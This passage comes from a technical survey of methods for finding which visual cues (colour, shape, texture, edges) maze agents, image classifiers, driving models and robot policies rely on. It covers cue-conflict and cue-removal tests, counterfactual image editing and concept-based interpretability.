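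Brown and Young compared colours with shapes by averaging the scores of all objects with a given feature. Shape usually mattered more, but this depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect overall. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls of the maze were also black.

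### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the goals an agent was trained on, without looking inside its network. Their method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden ("latent") numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them.

The model describes an object by a list φ, which has a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. The object's value is

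V(φ) = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of constants shared by all agents. It controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. If the maze contains only that object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is e^V / (1 + e^V). Simulated training adjusts w to make the agent reach its goal more often, and settles when the goal's value is 1/τ, where τ is another fitted constant. With K = SSᵀ, training on a goal φ changes the value of any other object φ′ by

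ΔV(φ′) = [1/τ − V(φ)] × (φ′ · Kφ) / (φ · Kφ).

The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The second is how similar the other object is to the goal, as the model measures it.

The diagonal of K gives the strength of each feature. The fitted values are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red is weaker than a cross but stronger than a diamond, which matches the behaviour of the two agents above.

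We can work through an example if we start every value at zero and ignore the effects of one feature on another. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value rises to 1/0.698 = 1.43. For a red cross, red and cross share this in proportion to their strengths. Red gets 1.43 × 4.5 / (4.5 + 8.9) = 0.48 and cross gets 0.95. The same calculation gives these values for other training histories:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
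|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond | 0 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

In the third row, the agent keeps the values it learned first. Nothing blue or diamond-shaped appears in the second stage, so that stage doesn't change the agent's response to either. Brown and Young saw this in a real agent with the same history. It still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after learning to find red crosses.

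In the fourth row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so a red cross starts at 0.81 and has only 0.62 left to gain. Part of that gain goes to red, and cross ends up with less than half the value it has in an agent trained only on red crosses. In the real agents too, when two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened it, and the new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

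The full model's predictions had an average error (KL divergence from the actual choices) of 0.151, where 0 is perfect. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368, and a version that used only the last goal gave 0.204, so earlier training clearly matters. Its order matters less, because a version without order information did almost as well, at 0.153. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model still predicted agents with two stages much better than chance (0.185 against 0.378).

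These results come from one type of network, with one seed for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed can change an agent's preference, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single agent's result.

### Why colour wins in one maze and shape in the other

Image resolution explains part of the original 89%, but not the disagreement between the two later studies. A maze square was about 13 pixels wide for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents and 16 for Brown and Young's, enough to show a recognisable shape in both cases. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

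The choice of colours probably matters more. Changing a yellow line to red removes one of its two colour channels, while the yellow gem keeps both. The red and blue goals in the other study used one channel each, so no agent could learn only part of a colour. Black also lowered the average for colour in that study. In the fitted model, the four training shapes have an average strength of 6.2 and the three training colours 3.6. Excluding black raises the colour average to 4.7, which closes about two fifths of the gap.

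The background also affects the results. The results for red and green lines were very different against the textured backgrounds, but much more alike when Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents on black backgrounds. The textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which makes an object easier to see in some channels than in others.

Training history can change what an individual agent prefers, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. Shape also tended to win among Brown and Young's agents with a single training stage, and the yellow-line agents had only one stage too.

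The studies also used different shapes and different networks, and nobody has varied these while keeping everything else the same. The most likely explanation is that each study compared particular colours with particular shapes. A choice between a yellow gem and a red line isn't enough to conclude that colour generally beats shape. A better test would use several colours and shapes, and check each object at the resolution and in the channels that the agent receives.

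### Texture and edges in image classifiers

The best-known cue-conflict test compares shape with texture, the repeating pattern of a surface such as fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The measure was

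shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where the two counts are the answers that matched the shape and the texture. People scored 95.9% and a standard network, ResNet-50, scored 22.1%. When the researchers trained the same type of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a guide, its score rose to 81%. The preference therefore came largely from the training images.

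They also tested edges alone by turning photographs into outline drawings. The networks did far worse than people, but the drawings looked nothing like the images the networks were trained on, so this could be another case of failure on unfamiliar input. The researchers therefore turned to cue conflict.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found several faults in the test. The shape-bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Such answers can be common because many of the images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, their answers matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so the score left out about three quarters of their answers.

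Kim and colleagues made a new set of images with clearer shapes and textures and scored how high each network ranked the correct label. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 with the old images and 0.49 with the new ones.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid broke up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also broke up what they call local shape, the outlines of an object's parts. Local shape is the closest of these cues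 to edges.

The table shows the share of accuracy that remained:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more when local shape was disrupted than when texture was smoothed, although this type of network had tended to classify by texture in the conflict test. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

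However, the edits weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also created false edges where the squares met. A larger loss of accuracy after the shuffle could mean that the network relied more on shape or that the shuffle did more damage.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the damage equal. They measured a fixed set of simple features in each image and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

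1 − J_edited / J_original.

One study blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture. But blur also weakens edges. At a typical setting, one measure of edge preservation fell to 0.57 of its original value. The networks may therefore have lost accuracy partly because they relied on sharp edges, and the result doesn't settle whether texture or sharp edges mattered more.

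Tests of agents have the same problem. If repainting a car changes an agent's steering more than blurring the car's edges does, the repaint may have been the bigger visual change. A tester could use Jiang and colleagues' method to choose a repaint and a blur that make cars about equally hard to tell from other objects, then compare their effects on the agent.

### Preference and reliance

The conflict test measures preference, which is the cue the agent follows when two cues point to different choices. The removal test measures reliance, which is how much performance falls when one cue is missing and nothing contradicts the others. An agent can prefer one cue and rely more on another.

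Suppose a maze agent gives an object 3 points for being yellow and 2 for being a line. It goes to the object with the most points, as long as that object has at least 2. Four of its ten mazes are bright and six are so dim that it can't detect colour. The tests give these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Yellow line | reaches it in 10 of 10 mazes |
| Line with the colour removed | reaches it in 10 of 10 |
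| Yellow object with the shape removed | reaches it in 4 of 10 |
| Yellow gem and red line in a bright maze | always chooses the gem |

The agent prefers colour, because yellow outscores a line whenever both are visible, but it relies on shape, which works in every maze while colour works in only four. It would find a line of another colour every time, though someone who ran only the conflict test might expect it to fail.

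An agent with redundant cues, like the braking model in the two-by-two example, may show almost no reliance on either cue, but it still has to choose between them when they conflict.

The quantity that matters depends on the situation. A robot told to fetch a red cup from a table that holds only a red bowl and a blue cup must choose between colour and shape, so its preference predicts which it will take. A driving model behind a single car in an unusual colour has no such choice to make, so the relevant measure is whether it still brakes.

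The maze experiments measured preference, while the tests with black cars in Freeway measured reliance. Adding trials with only one object would easily measure both on the same agent. If an agent prefers a yellow gem to a red line but still goes straight to the red line when it is the only object, the agent doesn't need the colour yellow. If the agent instead wanders until time runs out, it may have chosen the gem only because it didn't recognise the line.

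## Editing camera images for driving and robot models

Games and simulated mazes draw every frame from a stored state, so an experimenter can change a car's colour there and let the software redraw the scene. A photograph of a street has no such state, so anyone who repaints a car in it has to decide which pixels belong to the car, how light falls on the new paint and how any reflection in a wet road should change. If the edit gets these details wrong, a driving model may respond to the errors rather than to the new colour.

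A recorded drive doesn't react to the model's choices, so a tester who edits its images can measure only the immediate effect on the model's response, not the small effects that would add up over a journey.

One way to alter a camera image is to change the real scene and photograph it again. This gives correct shadows and reflections, but it is slow and impossible for existing footage. A simulator, like a game, has a state that the tester can edit, but a model may behave differently on simulated images. A formula that brightens or blurs chosen pixels is predictable but crude. Most of the methods below use generative models, which have learned from many photographs to produce realistic images.

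### Rearranging a street scene with OCTET

If software may change any pixel, it can usually flip a network's output with changes too small for anyone to see, and these explain nothing to a person. Zemni, Chen and colleagues, in *OCTET*, presented in 2023, avoid this by searching only among images that a generator can draw. They explain classifiers trained on 20,000 street scenes to predict whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. These classifiers don't drive, though their labels describe driving decisions. The method has four steps:

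1. A network converts the photograph into 40 "blobs", which roughly correspond to objects and parts of the scene. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, proportions and rotation, and a longer list of numbers for its style. The generator draws the blobs as ellipses and turns them into a street scene. Nobody labelled the objects for it.
2. Because this first conversion is rough, software adjusts the blobs until the redrawn scene resembles the photograph and produces similar activity inside the classifier. The reconstruction should also get the same decision as the photograph.
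3. The user sets the opposite decision as the target and chooses what may change: positions, styles or both, in the whole scene or only in selected blobs.
4. Software changes the permitted numbers to make the following sum as small as possible.

L(M(G(φ, ψ)), y) + λ Σ_k (‖φ_k − φ_k^q‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k^q‖₁)

Here φ_k holds the five spatial numbers of blob k, ψ_k holds its style, and q marks their values in the reconstruction. G is the generator, M is the classifier and y is the target decision. The first term is large while the decision differs from the target. The second term, weighted by λ, adds up the absolute changes to all the blobs, which favours a few large changes over many small ones.

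The classifier made the target decision for about 80% to 100% of the resulting images, depending on the label and λ. In one scene, "stop" depended on the distance to the car in front. When Zemni and colleagues allowed only style to change, brake lights also made a difference. In another scene, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier didn't predict "stop". The prediction changed when that car came closer and its lights stood out more. It also changed when a different vehicle appeared with its brake lights on, which Zemni and colleagues hadn't expected.

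OCTET can separate an object's position and size from its appearance, which occlusion can't do. But its style numbers cover colour, texture and detailed shape together, so changing the style doesn't separate colour from edges. Zemni and colleagues also applied the method to a model that marks where a car may drive. The model marked a lane behind broken white lines as drivable, but not a lane behind a double yellow line. These markings differ in colour, number and continuity, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

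The search can also miss a property that the classifier uses. Suppose the score for "stop" has to rise by 6. Each unit of change in the blob's numbers raises the score by 3 if it moves a car and by 2 if it restyles the car. Moving the car alone takes 6 / 3 = 2 units of change, restyling it alone takes 6 / 2 = 3, and any mixture takes something in between. The software will therefore only move the car, although style also affects the score. Running the search again with positions fixed would reveal the effect of style. However, we can't use these amounts to rank the two properties, because the sizes of a unit of position and a unit of style are arbitrary features of the generator.

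### Can people use these images?

Zemni and colleagues tested whether OCTET's counterfactual images help people find a fault in a classifier. They trained the classifier to predict whether the car could turn right, but deliberately made it so that cars on either side of the road could affect the answer, when only obstacles on the right should matter. Twenty people saw photographs, the classifier's decisions and OCTET's images. Another 20 saw only the photographs and decisions. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions for new photographs, without seeing any explanations, and described what they had understood about it.

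People who had seen OCTET's images were right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others (p = 0.0028). In a later talk, *Explaining vision-based driving models*, Zablocki (2025) reported that 65% of the first group and 0% of the second detected the bias. The OCTET paper gives the same percentages, but it counted anyone who used the word "left" in their description. The 65% was 13 people out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. Nobody in the study saw saliency maps, so it doesn't show that counterfactual images work better than maps. The planted flaw also concerned where the cars were, so it is still unknown whether people would notice a dependence on colour or edges when both are combined in one style.

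### SAFE and the limits of its saliency map

OCTET's user can choose which objects may change. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, in *SAFE*, argue that this choice can lead to a poor explanation, because a smaller change elsewhere might have flipped the decision. Their method lets a saliency map guide the edit. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the original decision, then gives the photograph, the map and the target decision to a generator. One part of the generator's training penalty is

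L_fuse = average of ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁,

where x is the photograph, x′ is the edited image and s is the saliency map, with values from 0 to 1. A change to a pixel with saliency 1 costs nothing under this term, while a pixel with saliency 0.25 carries 75% of the full cost. Other penalties reward realism, the target decision and the ability to turn the edited image back into the original.

In one example, SAFE changed a classifier's decision from "stop" to "go" by fading out the vehicle in front. In another, it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. The classifier gave the target decision for 93.8% of SAFE's images. Samadi and colleagues compare this with 96.1% for OCTET and report much better realism scores for SAFE, but they took OCTET's results from its own paper, where OCTET explained a different classifier and its images had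 twice the width and height.

Errors in the Grad-CAM map affect SAFE's edits, because the penalty discourages changes wherever the map is dark. If the map misses the part of the image that matters, the generator has to flip the decision some other way. The map is also coarse, as Grad-CAM maps usually are. If it came from the last convolutional layer of the classifier, a ResNet50, it would have only 4 by 8 cells for a 128-by-256 image.

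The saliency map's ambiguity also remains, because fading out a vehicle removes its colour, edges and identity together. Occlusion does the same with a less realistic fill. Samadi and colleagues take the location of the changed pixels as a sign that the classifier learned to focus on relevant features. That argument is circular, because the training penalty pushed the changes into the salient areas.

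### Changing one property gradually

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), start with a named property instead of a region. They give an image-editing model a written instruction such as "change the fur color to black", make the edit stronger in small steps, and record a classifier's output at each step.

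The editing model draws an image by repeatedly estimating and removing noise. At each stage it makes one estimate with the instruction and one without, then combines them:

estimate = e(no text) + s × [e(text) − e(no text)].

The number s is the guidance scale, and raising it makes the image follow the instruction more closely. In one example, raising s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15 produced 92 versions of the same animal with steadily darker fur.

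The score, called the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the output's change per step. If the output is a probability, a score of 0.01 means that the probability changes by one percentage point per step on average. Averaging absolute changes detects effects that comparing only the first and last images would not show. Suppose an age classifier's probability of "old" goes 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 as a young person's hair turns from brown through grey to platinum blond. The first and last outputs are equal, but the average change per step is 0.4.

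Random jumps in the output can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recalculate the score each time and check whether the original score is unusual at the 1% level. For example, the orderly outputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have an average step of 0.25, but shuffling them into 0, 0.75, 0.25, 1 and 0.5 raises it to 0.625. An orderly effect's score is therefore unusual because it is lower than the shuffled scores.

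The test therefore checks whether the output follows the edit in an orderly way, not whether the effect is large. In one experiment, darkening the background changed a classifier's output by only 0.00006 per step, and the result was still significant. The test also doesn't identify which property caused the change. If the editor gradually darkens the background along with the fur, a classifier that uses only the background will pass the test for fur.

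### Cats, dogs and fur colour

To check the method against a known answer, Penzel and Denzler trained three cat-or-dog classifiers: one on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of a light dog, both biased classifiers changed their answers to follow the colour, while the unbiased one still answered "dog". The scores for this photograph were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Across all the dark cats in the test set, the scores differed more clearly, at 0.0047, 0.0031 and 0.0015.

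They then used the score to predict whether a fur edit would change a classifier's answer. For comparison, they measured how much six kinds of saliency map changed when they edited the fur. They set each method's threshold to the value that made it most accurate.

| Training photographs | Property gradient | Saliency methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.13% | 84.67–84.83% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 84.27% | 58.63–67.70% |
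| Dark dogs, light cats | 82.20% | 56.50–67.10% |

For the unbiased classifier, the saliency methods' results are so similar that they may have predicted "no change" almost every time, which works well if the edit rarely changes the answer. The property gradient's large advantage with the biased classifiers also calls for caution, because it is calculated from the classifier's outputs during the edit, which already show whether the answer changes. The saliency methods had to infer this from the maps. Like the edits to Amidar's score display, the experiment shows that comparing maps before and after an edit is a poor way to measure its effect, but it doesn't show that the property gradient can predict a failure before anybody has made the edit.

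The saliency maps also didn't show which property drove the prediction. In an appendix to the 2025 version of *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior*, most of the saliency methods highlighted the dog's head, but the model could have been responding to the head's shape, the ears or the fur colour. The property edit tested fur colour directly.

Penzel and Denzler tested their method only on classifiers, but it needs only a model's outputs, so a tester could apply it to an agent's steering command. The tester would have to edit every frame in the agent's input consistently, and the result might hold for only one version of the agent. When Penzel and Denzler tracked the effect of grey hair on an age classifier during training, the measured effect rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the classifier almost always got the unedited photograph right.

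### Changing the real scene

Robot laboratories can often change the objects on the table instead of using generated images. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes six changes, each made separately: moving the target object by 10 centimetres, adding distracting objects, turning off the room light, laying a cloth over the table, moving the camera and starting the arm from a different position. The robot then attempts the whole task, so small effects can build up. The six changes test sensitivity to the scene and to position, but not to the target object's colour or shape, which stay the same.

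Simulation allows more repetitions. The policies in *RoboLab* (2026) succeeded in 90–100% of trials under different shadows, colour temperatures and light levels, and changing the textures of the background and table lowered success by less than 5%. These results suggest that the policies tolerate changes to their surroundings, but a policy that identifies an object by its red colour could pass the texture tests and still fail when somebody repaints the object.

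Coloured light comes closer to testing an object's colour. In *RoboLight* (2026), a policy stacked red, green and blue cubes under controlled lights. Most failures happened because the gripper closed in the wrong place, and the robot then carried on stacking with nothing in its grip. Changing the light's colour affected some cubes much more than others, especially the green one, while changing its direction affected them more evenly. The cubes' shapes didn't change, so the policy must have relied partly on how the cubes looked to locate them.

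Coloured light changes brightness as well as hue, so this isn't a pure test of hue. In an invented example, a green cube reflects 10% of red light, 80% of green and 10% of blue, and a red cube reflects 80%, 10% and 10%. In white light, the greyscale formula gives them brightnesses of 0.51 and 0.31. Halving the green and blue light brings both cubes to 0.27. The green cube has lost nearly half its brightness and the red one about a ninth, so their contrast with the table changes by different amounts.

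### Crossing the instruction with a visual cue

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If each task always appears with its own background during training, a policy can choose the task from the background and ignore the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by pairing task A with cue A and task B with cue B in training, then swapping the cues. The shortcut rate is the percentage of swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training instead of the instructed one.

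On a real two-armed robot, they used the colour of a cup as the cue. In training, a green cup always went to the right and a purple cup to the left. In a second experiment, the purple cup also came with a blue towel in the background. They tested a policy called SmolVLA and a variant, V1, built on the previous version of its vision-language network. The last column is what remains after subtracting the successes and shortcuts:

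| Cue in training | Policy | Success, usual pairing | Success, swapped | Shortcut rate | Other failures, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Cup colour | V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Cup colour and towel | V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The cup-colour experiment isolates colour, since the cup keeps its place and shape, but it tests colour against an instruction rather than against shape or edges. The shortcut rate also understates the effect of colour. SmolVLA never followed the colour to the wrong task, yet swapping the colours lowered its success by 17.5 percentage points. Perhaps the conflict between colour and instruction disturbed its movements without changing which arm it used.

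Adding the towel had a large effect on V1, but Gerigk and colleagues didn't test the towel alone on this robot. V1 may have followed the towel and ignored the cup, or it may have needed both cues to override the instruction. Each result also comes from one trained copy and 40 swapped trials, so the exact percentages could easily change.

In simulation, where the cue was the camera's viewpoint, three other policies had shortcut rates of 99–100%. SmolVLA had a rate of 0% but succeeded in only 10% of swapped trials, so a low shortcut rate doesn't prove that a policy follows instructions well. V1, trained on the same data, had a rate of 45%. A tester therefore can't determine from the training data alone which shortcut a policy has learned.

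### Finding likely shortcuts in the training data

The training data can still suggest what to test. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, point out that large robot datasets combine many smaller collections, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. They measure how much an irrelevant factor, such as viewpoint, reveals about a relevant one, such as the object's position, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two equally large collections with no viewpoints or positions in common, the value is

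I = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the collections: the entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and positions in each, added together. The formula assumes that viewpoint and position vary independently within each collection. If each has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and I is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the position exactly. With four equally common viewpoints and four positions in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and I falls to 1/3.

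Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm by training a policy on one object from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials, and they rated its shortcut behaviour at 0.6, where 0 means none. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and removed the shortcut behaviour. But more variety isn't always better. When they increased the number of viewpoints in a simulator from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, success in the swapped test fell to zero.

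These experiments separate viewpoint from the object and instruction, but they don't separate the properties of a single object from one another. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't identified the specific shortcuts learned from large datasets. Their measure can still help in choosing which property to edit. For example, if every cup that a robot lifted in training was red, cup colour should be one of the first properties to edit.

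### Regions and memories in navigation models

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (September 2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, examined four models that follow written directions through buildings. They blurred parts of the current image and measured how far the planned path moved. They also marked the regions a person would consider relevant to the next move. Between 48% and 66% of the most sensitive 1% of each image lay inside those regions, depending on the model. The models were therefore often about as sensitive to places that seemed irrelevant as to relevant ones, possibly because of spurious features or too little variety in training.

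The test separates the effects of different image regions, but blurring a doorway weakens both its edges and its fine texture, and a human label of "relevant" doesn't show which of them the model uses. In other tests in the same study, Makowski and colleagues separated the effects of different types of input by blurring stored images of earlier steps, deleting words from the directions and replacing words with their opposites.

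The memory test also shows that a model's immediate response can be a poor guide to how well it completes a journey. AwareVLN changed its next move relatively little when its stored images were blurry, but with 90% of them blurred throughout the journey, its success rate fell from 58% to 16%. CorrectNav's moves changed more readily, yet its success rate fell only from 56% to 36%. Models can recover from some changed moves, while the effects of others grow along the way.

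Only some of these methods address the choice between object, colour and edges:

| Method | What it can separate |
|---|---|
| OCTET | position and size from appearance, but not colour from edges |
| SAFE | salient regions from the rest of the image |
| Property gradients | any property that the editor can change cleanly, so far only for classifiers |
| Gerigk and colleagues | viewpoint, background or cup colour from the instruction |
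| Xing and colleagues | viewpoint from the object and instruction |
| Makowski and colleagues | regions, stored images and words |

### When the editor changes something else

Image-editing models are trained on photographs in which properties occur together, so a request to change one property may also change another. Penzel and Denzler asked their editor to darken or brighten the background and leave the animal's fur colour unchanged. In one failed edit the animal changed more than the background, and in another the background changed correctly but the animal turned into a different one. Strong edits to people's hair also produced unwanted marks. These edits are fat-hand interventions because they changed more than the one property named in the instruction.

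They replaced the failed background edits with a simple formula that darkened or brightened pixels near the image borders. This gave them more control, but strong versions also affected the animals, and the unbiased classifier began to label some dogs as cats, so a simple edit can fail in the same way as a sophisticated one.

A tester can measure some of these problems, for example by subtracting the original image from the edited one and looking for changes outside the car. The steps of a gradual edit need checking too. Penzel and Denzler found that the same guidance scale darkened some animals much sooner than others, so a step in one photograph isn't equivalent to a step in another. It would be better to plot the response against the measured colour of the fur than against the editor's setting.

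An edit can also change the correct action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that recolouring a kitchen counter leaves a recorded movement valid, but changing a cup's shape may make the original grasp wrong. A robot that responds differently to the reshaped cup may therefore be acting correctly.

### When the image is unlike the training images

Even a clean edit can fail as a test if the edited image is unfamiliar to the model. Researchers often measure realism by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, but a good overall score doesn't guarantee that any particular image is realistic. A network may also respond to traces of the generator that people can't see. OCTET's second step provides a useful baseline for this problem, because it reconstructs the original photograph with the same generator that makes the counterfactual image. Comparing the counterfactual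 with this reconstruction instead of the original photograph removes much of the generator's effect.

Tests with other editors need a control edit, as tests in games do. If repainting a parked bicycle changes the steering as much as repainting the car ahead, the editor is a more likely cause than the car's colour. *Physical AI* also warns that editing a video one frame at a time can make the frames inconsistent.

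*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits the background, lighting or surrounding objects in a robot's camera images, then uses anomaly detection to measure how unfamiliar the edited images are and estimate how much performance will suffer. A laboratory can use these estimates to identify dangerous conditions without risking a robot. But an unusual image may score badly whether or not the policy relied on the edited property, so a bad score doesn't show that the policy relies on it.

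### When nobody thinks of the right property

Property gradients can test only properties that someone has named. OCTET doesn't need a named property, but it can find only changes that its generator can produce.

In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) try to widen the search. They collect many counterfactual images, use a vision-language model to describe how each differs from its original, and have a language model turn the descriptions into possible explanations. They then test each explanation by adding or removing the feature in new images and measuring the change in the classifier's output. This separate test matters because the counterfactual search might have flipped the decision through a faint pattern that happened to accompany the visible feature.

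For the flawed "turn right" classifier, Zablocki's talk lists candidates including traffic in the left lane, which is the planted flaw, and a wet road and a bright dashboard, which a tester might never have considered. The talk reports 100% bias detection with these explanations. The published version of *GIFT* also reports unexpected biases in classifiers of faces and driving scenes.

A property can still be lost between one step and the next. In one of the talk's examples, the description of a counterfactual image mentions that a car in the middle lane has become slightly redder. The list of candidate explanations includes red traffic lights but not the colour of cars, so the final round of edits would never test car colour.

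## Looking for colour, edge and object features inside the network

A tester can look inside the network, instead of editing the image, to find out what it computes from the highlighted region. If one internal unit responds to red and another to outlines, comparing how much each contributes to the agent's response may show which property the agent uses.

Many pixel agents are convolutional networks. Each layer slides many small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. An ordinary saliency map adds up effects that pass through all of a layer's channels, often hundreds. The methods below split this map into one map for each channel or combination of channels, then try to find out what that channel or combination responds to. The aim is to find concepts, meaning here features that a person can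 name, such as "red" or "wheel".

### Splitting the map by channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the attention profiles of Beylier and colleagues. The ordinary rule for passing relevance back from one layer to the layer below is

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of unit j, z_ij is the amount that unit i in the layer below contributes to it, and z_j is the sum of all such contributions. CRP adds a switch:

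R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × s_j × R_j.

In the layer under study, s_j is 1 for the units the user has chosen and 0 for the rest. Making and interpreting the map for one channel takes five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activity of every unit.
2. Start with the value of the response and pass relevance back to the layer under study.
3. Keep the relevance of the chosen channel and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
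4. Pass what is left back to the pixels, which gives the map for that channel.
5. Search a collection of images for those in which the channel had the most relevance, and crop them to the parts that mattered. These reference images suggest what the channel encodes.

CRP needs access to the network's weights and a collection of images, but no labels. A person has to look at the reference images and decide what they have in common.

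In an invented example, an agent brakes for a car four pixels wide. Each car pixel has a redness of 1 and a brightness of 1, while the road has 0 for both. A red unit adds up the redness of the car's pixels and halves the total, which gives 2. An outline unit adds the jumps in brightness at the car's left and right ends, which also gives 2. The braking response is the sum of the two units, 4, which is split into a relevance of 2 for each unit.

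All four pixels contributed equally to the red unit, so each gets (0.5 / 2) × 2 = 0.5. Only the end pixels contributed to the outline unit, so each of those gets (1 / 2) × 2 = 1.

| | First pixel | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the red unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Map for the outline unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole map | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

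An ordinary saliency map would show only the bottom row, which covers the car and is brightest at the car's ends. A reader could easily mistake it for an edge detector's map, although half the response comes from the colour. If we repaint the car blue and keep its brightness the same, the red unit drops to 0 and the response drops to 2, as expected from the split.

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which channel represents red, or whether any does. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, applied CRP to networks that locate objects in photographs. To test whether CRP finds the channels that matter, they switched off the most relevant ones first and scored how far the output fell, with a higher score for a bigger fall. For a network that labels street scenes, the average score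 was 4.90 when they ranked channels by relevance and 2.91 when they ranked them by average activity. But the relevance was spread so widely that, depending on the network, someone would have to examine between 18% and 42% of the channels to account for 80% of it.

They also found that a detector relied partly on dog channels to detect frisbees. When they painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee output by about 6% in photographs with both a dog and a frisbee, and made no significant difference when there was no dog. This effect was as predicted but small, so dogs may also affect frisbee detection through other routes.

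### Testing for a concept you can name

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", starts with a concept instead of a channel. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. Software records a layer's activity for both sets and trains a simple classifier to separate them with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, so moving the activity along v makes it more like the activity for stripes. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its pictures for which

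g · v > 0,

where g is the gradient of the class's output with respect to the layer's activity. A score of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" means that in 90% of zebra pictures, slightly more "stripes" in the layer would raise the zebra output.

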